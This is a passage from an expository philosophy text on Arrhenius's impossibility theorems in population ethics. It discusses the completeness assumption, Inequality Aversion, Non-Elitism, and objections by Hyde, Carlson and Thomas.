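The proof, however, applies the priority principle to only one background population, the ten people in A. With *k* = 0.99, geometrism gives A ∪ A′ ∪ E a score of about 1,398 and A ∪ B about 977, so it agrees with the proof at that step. It disagrees with the proof only in the two comparisons between equal and unequal populations. Disputing the priority principle alone therefore does little to defend geometrism.

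### Where completeness comes in

Three of the six conditions forbid a ranking from counting certain populations as better than others. The proof also relies on inferences such as the one from "A ∪ C is not better than D" to "D is at least as good as A ∪ C". This inference is valid if the ranking is complete. Otherwise the two populations might be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

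The proof makes an inference of this kind five times. It does so twice with the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion and once each with the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. The other is in the first half, where the proof moves from the assumption that adding B doesn't make A worse to the claim that A ∪ B is at least as good as A. Arrhenius states that the theorem "will not work without the completeness assumption".

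One version of critical-level utilitarianism uses a range of critical levels, for example from 0 to 10. A population is better than one of a different size only if it scores higher at every level in the range. At a critical level of 0, D scores 6,060 and A scores 1,000. At 10, D scores −9,090 and A scores 900. Neither is better, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without counting A as at least as good as D. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion in the same way, and it meets all six conditions as Arrhenius words them. The theory accepts every comparison in the circle between populations of the same size. However, in the two comparisons between a population of 16 and one of 1,515, it treats the populations as incomparable, which breaks the circle.

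Hyde uses the same gap to reject the theorem. In the ninth step, Arrhenius infers from avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion that A ∪ A′ ∪ F is at least as good as A ∪ A′ ∪ E. Hyde objects that it follows only that A ∪ A′ ∪ E is not better. That would be right if the ranking could be incomplete, but Arrhenius defines a welfarist axiology as a complete ordering before the proof begins. The inference is therefore valid, and Hyde's objection is a reason to question the assumption of completeness, which Arrhenius makes openly.

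Hyde also applies the objection inconsistently. Hyde grants the first half of the proof because its result is consistent with a satisfactory theory, but that half makes three inferences of the kind Hyde rejects in the second. Someone who gives up completeness has no reason to accept the first half's result. Hyde calls the objection a denial of transitivity, but transitivity is a separate assumption from completeness. The theory with a range of critical levels is transitive but incomplete.

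Hyde also argues that people would prefer A ∪ A′ ∪ E, with its one slightly unhappy person, to a world in which 1,500 lives are barely worth living. Hyde regards the unhappy person as a necessary sacrifice for the happiness of the others. But the fifteen happy people are at 100 in both populations, so their happiness does not depend on that person's unhappiness. Apart from the claim about sacrifice, the argument resembles one that Carlson gave in 1998. Carlson thought it reasonable to prefer a large population in which almost everyone has an excellent life and one person is just below zero to an enormous one consisting mostly of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius suspects that this intuition comes from thinking of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them, which by definition they are not. Arrhenius also concedes that the case may be a reason to distrust such general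 intuitions, so rejecting the Sadistic Conclusion is a less secure starting point than its name suggests.

### Arrhenius's defence of completeness

Arrhenius defends completeness by arguing that a welfarist who thinks some populations are incomparable must explain why in terms of welfare. The obvious explanation is that different people's welfare can't be compared. But this would make far too many populations incomparable, and it would lead to impossibility theorems like Kenneth Arrow's, which arise even when the same people exist in every alternative. If welfare is comparable between people, it is unclear why a population at welfare level 100 should be incomparable with one at level 4.

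Someone might instead appeal to values other than welfare. If liberty also matters and can't be weighed against welfare, a freer population could be incomparable with a happier one. Arrhenius replies that the theorem can be restricted to populations that are equally good in every respect except welfare. In the dissertation, Arrhenius also considers the possibility that some lives are incomparable in welfare, so that populations made up of such lives would be incomparable too. But this wouldn't make the populations in the proof incomparable, since a life at 100 is clearly better than one at 4.

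These arguments shift the burden of proof to the other side but don't settle the matter. A believer in incomparability could answer that the welfarist reason lies in population size. It may be indeterminate how good a life must be for its addition to improve the world, and a range of critical levels expresses this indeterminacy. The more damaging objection is that the resulting theory denies that 1,200 decent lives are better than ten lives of torment. If critical levels range from 0 to 10, ten people at −100 score −1,000 at the lowest level and −1,100 at the highest, while 1,200 people at 9 score 10,800 and −1,200. The larger population scores higher at the lowest level but lower at the highest, so the theory does not rank it as better.

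More recent proposals allow incomparability to come in degrees. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal of this kind can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks. In any case, as Carlson (2015) notes in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Arrhenius's later theorems do not assume completeness.

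## Objections to the condition and the weaker ones that replaced it

Parfit's doubt about the egalitarian condition applies, for example, when a few people in the unequal population have great art and deep friendships, while everyone in the equal one has only potatoes and Muzak. Thomas (2016) raises a similar worry in *Topics in Population Ethics*. The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle assumes that nothing can override equality and total welfare when both favour the same population, but the number of lives above some level of sufficiency might also matter. In the proof of 2000, 1,515 people at welfare 2 replace a population that includes fifteen people at 100, so no excellent lives remain.

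In reply, Arrhenius supposed that the good things in both populations are of equal quality, which is possible even when welfare levels are far apart. One of Thomas's examples compares a life of a hundred years of intense pleasure and one neutral minute with a life of one minute of the same pleasure and a hundred neutral years. The proof could be restricted to lives like these, but then the Repugnant Conclusion would also have to be unacceptable for such lives. Someone who rejects it mainly because it gives up the best things for Muzak and potatoes may not find it unacceptable in that case. The reply therefore works only against people who also have other reasons to object to the Repugnant Conclusion.

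### Lives without a common scale

Griffin's view threatens the condition in a different way. He thinks that fifty years at a very high level of well-being may outrank any number of years barely worth living. Arrhenius reads this as a basic ranking, not one reached by adding up the years. Griffin similarly says that weighing a few Rembrandts against the rest of the Dutch School is not a matter of arithmetic. On this view, some groups of lives may share an interval scale, but not a group that contains both very high and very low welfare.

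If so, a population that mixes excellent and poor lives has no average welfare, and the egalitarian condition doesn't apply to it. Griffin can then accept mere addition and reject the Repugnant Conclusion without violating the condition. Arrhenius considers this a legitimate way out of Ng's argument, and answers it in the dissertation with a condition that doesn't mention averages.

The Inequality Aversion Condition applies to any three welfare levels, with *a* higher than *b* and *b* higher than *c*. For any number *n* of people at *a*, there must be some larger number *m* of people at *c* such that a population of *n* + *m* people at *b* is at least as good as one with *n* people at *a* and *m* at *c*. The condition requires only that lives can be ordered by welfare. A theory could satisfy it by favouring equality whenever the worst off make up at least 99.99 per cent of the population.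 With ten people at *a*, 99,990 at *c* would then be enough, whatever the distances between the levels. Maximax violates the condition because no number of people at *c* is ever enough.

Griffin's theory also violates Inequality Aversion, if Arrhenius is right that the theory allows mere addition. Suppose that some group of excellent lives is better than any population of very poor ones. Adding very poor lives to the group doesn't make things worse. By Inequality Aversion, if enough poor lives are added, the mixture is no better than a population in which everyone has the same, slightly higher but still very low, level of welfare. That population is therefore at least as good as the excellent lives alone, which contradicts the assumption.

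### How much weaker the new condition is

If real numbers represent welfare, the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle implies Inequality Aversion. The equal population at *b* has the higher total when

$$(n+m)b > na+mc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m(b-c) > n(a-b).$$

The right-hand side stays fixed while the left-hand side grows with *m*, so a large enough *m* always satisfies the inequality. The equal population is then better, and so at least as good. With ten people at 100, equality at 2 and the others at 1, the inequality holds for any *m* above 980. Merely avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion implies that the equal population is at least as good only if the ranking is complete, because otherwise the two populations might be incomparable.

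The implication doesn't hold in the other direction. Arrhenius's counterexample is a theory on which an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size only if its total welfare is, say, ten times as high. This theory violates the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, but it doesn't always satisfy Inequality Aversion. A population with everyone at welfare level 2 never has twice the total welfare of one of the same size with ten people at 100 and the rest at 1, so it can't reach the tenfold margin.

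A better counterexample is a theory that adds the squares of positive welfare levels and subtracts the squares of negative ones. It ranks (14, 4), with a score of 212, above (10, 10), with a score of 200, so it implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. Yet it satisfies Inequality Aversion, because the proof above also works when the numbers are squared. For example, a population with ten people at 100 and 33,320 at 1 is exactly as good as one with the same number of people all at 2.

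The same theory illustrates one of Thomas's objections to the original principle. If the squares were the correct measure of welfare, the theory would satisfy the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Anyone who finds the principle compelling must therefore say which numerical scale for welfare they mean and why totals on that scale matter. Expected utility theory offers one such scale, based on choices under risk, but Thomas points out that its axioms are open to dispute. Inequality Aversion avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of welfare levels, which squaring positive levels doesn't change.

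### The pin-prick case

Arrhenius raises another objection in the dissertation, which applies to both conditions. Suppose that lives at the two lower levels differ only by a single, mildly painful pin-prick. If a pin-prick lowers welfare by 0.001, the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle implies that sparing about 990,000 people a pin-prick can make up for ten people dropping from 100 to about 1. Inequality Aversion implies only that sparing some number of people a pin-prick would be enough. One might reasonably think that no number would be, or that such different gains and losses are incomparable. Carlson finds the condition contestable for a similar reason, but uses one extra second of mild pleasure instead of a pin-prick.

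Some people may resist the condition because they imagine taking something away from people who already have it. Arrhenius points out that the populations may consist of different people, in which case nobody loses anything. If the worry is about property or other rights, the condition doesn't apply, because it compares populations that differ only in welfare.

A defender of the objection could accept Inequality Aversion when the worst off gain something significant and reject it when they gain very little. This would block the route to the Repugnant Conclusion only if every significant gain lifted a person out of very low welfare, which Arrhenius doubts. For example, a child with an incurable disease will die before the age of ten, and a medicine could add a couple of years. The gain is significant, but the child's lifetime welfare remains very low because the life is still short.

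### From Non-Elitism to Inequality Aversion

Arrhenius's main answer is to derive Inequality Aversion from a condition that doesn't involve weighing great losses against trivial gains. The Non-Elitism Condition concerns three welfare levels, the highest only slightly above the middle one. Under this condition, for one person at the highest level, there is some number of people at the lowest level such that moving that person down and all the others up to the middle level results in a population at least as good as the original. This must be true whoever else exists, provided that their welfare lies between the lowest and highest levels.

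Suppose that welfare levels are whole numbers, that a difference of 1 is slight, and that two gains are always enough to make up for one slight loss. The population starts with two people at 5 and sixteen at 1.

| | At 5 | At 4 | At 3 | At 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| After one move | 1 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| After two moves | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| After eight moves | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

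In each of the first two moves, one person falls from 5 to 4 and two rise from 1 to 4. In each of the other six, one person falls from 4 to 3 and two rise from 1 to 3. By Non-Elitism, no move makes the population worse, so by transitivity eighteen people at 3 are at least as good as the starting population. The same procedure works for any three levels and any number of people at the top, if enough people are at the bottom.

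Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of people be enough, and that number can be enormous. If *k* gains make up for each slight loss, the upper group becomes *k* + 1 times as large each time it moves down a level. Even if one gain were always enough, bringing ten people from level 100 down to level 2 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ people, while the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle requires fewer than a thousand.

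In the pin-prick case, the welfare levels can be a single pin-prick apart. Each move then makes one person worse off by a pin-prick and benefits others by at least as much. Someone who still thinks the final result is worse must reject either transitivity or one of the moves. Arrhenius thinks it would be "disingenuous" to reject Non-Elitism just because of what it implies. An objector should point to a comparison that the condition gets wrong. Arrhenius doubts there is one, because rejecting the condition means holding that sometimes only the welfare of the best off counts.

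### The later theorems

A version of Inequality Aversion appeared in print before the theorem it was meant to improve on. The 1999 paper refers to that theorem, published in 2000, as a work of 1998. Arrhenius names two drawbacks of it: it requires an interval scale and it assumes completeness. The theorem in the 1999 paper replaces the egalitarian condition with a Minimal Inequality Aversion Condition. Its conditions state that one population is at least as good as another, so the proof doesn't have to infer this from the claim that the other isn't better. The proof also compares equal and unequal populations once rather than twice.

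The formal version of the 1999 condition is stronger than it should be, because it fixes the number of badly off people before specifying their welfare or the welfare level under equality. Even total utilitarianism can violate it. Suppose the condition sets this number at a million when there are ten people at 100. If the million are at 1 and equality would put everyone at 1.0001, the million would gain 100 units in total while the ten would lose about 990. The dissertation removes the problem by fixing all three welfare levels before the number. The proof is unaffected because it uses the condition for only one set of levels.

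Arrhenius eventually presented six numbered theorems. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* sets out the conditions each one uses. All six use Egalitarian Dominance, the Dominance Principle limited to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal.

| Theorem | Where it appeared | Further egalitarian condition | Assumption about additional people |
|---|---|---|---|
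| First | Dissertation | None | More people can make up for a slight fall in welfare |
| Second | Dissertation | Inequality Aversion | Adding good lives while benefiting everyone else doesn't make things worse |
| Third | Dissertation | Inequality Aversion | Adding good lives is at least as good as adding bad ones |
| Fourth | Dissertation | Non-Elitism | Adding good lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible ones |
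| Fifth | 2003 paper | General Non-Elitism | Same as the second |
| Sixth | 2009 paper, revised in 2011 | Non-Elitism | Same as the fourth |

General Non-Elitism removes the restriction on other people's welfare. None of the theorems assumes completeness, and the version of the sixth theorem in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) allows even two lives to be incomparable in welfare.

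The fifth and sixth theorems are also directed at people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The fifth requires only that a theory avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a population of excellent lives is worse than one with any given number of terrible lives, provided the second population also has enough lives barely worth living. The sixth uses a slightly stronger condition that also applies when other people exist. It says that for any background population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

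Thomas found a mistake in the proof of the sixth theorem. Arrhenius chooses the numbers of excellent and terrible lives to suit one background population, then uses them with a larger one. The proof can be fixed by requiring that the same number of terrible lives, at the same level, work for every background population. Thomas thinks this slight strengthening is unlikely to cause further controversy, and it doesn't affect the derivation from Non-Elitism.

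Arrhenius has long planned to present the theorems in a book, *Population Ethics*, from Oxford University Press. The 2011 paper lists it as a publication of that year, but *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (Arrhenius 2021) still calls it forthcoming, and it does not appear to have been published since. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* is a separate collection of essays by various philosophers.

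### Whether small steps are enough

The derivation from Non-Elitism works only if a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any lower one. Arrhenius supports this by assuming that there are only finitely many levels between any two. If there is always another level between any two, he argues, the theorem can use a selection of levels that are only slightly apart. Carlson replies that welfare levels may fit neither description, and that a suitable selection doesn't always exist even when there is always another level in between.

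Carlson's example represents each life as a pair of whole numbers. The first number measures a superior kind of welfare and the second an inferior kind, and any difference in the first outweighs any difference in the second, however large. One population is better than another if it has more superior welfare in total, or if the superior totals are equal and it has more inferior welfare in total. Two lives differ slightly only if they have the same amount of superior welfare.

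Ten people at (1, 0) and *m* people at (0, 1) have a total of (10, *m*). If everyone were at (0, 2), the total would be (0, 20 + 2*m*), which is lower however large *m* is. The theory therefore violates Inequality Aversion, but it satisfies Non-Elitism. For example, raising one person from (0, 1) to (1, 4) outweighs another person's fall from (1, 5) to (1, 4). The chain of small moves never reaches (0, 2), because slight steps down from (1, 0) lead only to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on.

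Thomas uses a theory of the same form, with love and money as the two kinds of welfare. It satisfies every condition of the first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems, as long as welfare need not consist of finitely many small steps. Only the second and third theorems exclude it, because they assume Inequality Aversion directly. The theory also satisfies the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle if a total can be a pair of amounts, one of love and one of money. The proof that this principle implies Inequality Aversion therefore also depends on representing welfare by real numbers.

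Both critics also deny that Inequality Aversion has much to do with inequality. Ordinary total utilitarianism satisfies it and the version with pairs does not, though both add up welfare regardless of how it is distributed. Arrhenius partly concedes this in the dissertation, where he says that "Non-Priority to the Best Off Condition" would also have been a suitable name. The condition rules out theories that always give priority to the best off, however many others could gain. This answers the complaint about the name, but the critics can still ask why a superior kind of welfare shouldn't have such priority.

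Carlson motivates such a view with a life that contains only seconds of mild pleasure. Each extra second improves the life by the same amount, but it never becomes as good as the best life imaginable. This can be true even if no single ingredient of a good life outweighs all the others. A very good life may require most of a list that includes knowledge, friendship, freedom and the appreciation of beauty, and adding one of these to an impoverished life may always be more than a slight improvement.

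Thomas, who doesn't defend the theory with pairs, gives a reason to think that small steps are enough after all. We can turn the life with a hundred years of intense pleasure into the life with one minute of it by shortening the pleasure a millisecond at a time. This takes about three trillion steps, none of which seems more than slight. To reject this argument, one must hold that some millisecond makes more than a slight difference, or that lives like these don't differ in the way that makes the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

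Thomas also argues from risk against a view of Parfit's, on which many lives of high quality are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each additional poor life adds as much value as the one before. Suppose one option gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of the excellent population and otherwise leads to a population of poor lives, while another guarantees ten times as many poor lives. If the risky option is worse, the excellent population is better than the smaller poor one by less than a trillion times as much as the larger poor one is. Adding enough poor lives would then outweigh the excellent population. The theory with pairs can avoid this only by favouring the risky option however small the chance of the excellent population.

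If small steps are enough, Thomas prefers to resist the theorems by appealing to vagueness. A tree one millimetre shorter than a tall tree seems to be tall too, but repeating this inference would make every tree tall. Suppose, similarly, that we rank populations first by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and use total welfare only to break ties. Non-Elitism then fails when a slight loss takes someone below the threshold for a very good life and the people who gain remain below it. But if the threshold is vague, no step is definitely the one at which this happens. This would explain why an objector can't meet Arrhenius's challenge to name the comparison that Non-Elitism gets wrong. Inequality Aversion, by contrast, definitely fails on this theory. And wherever one draws the line, no number of gains below it can make up for one person's slight loss across it.
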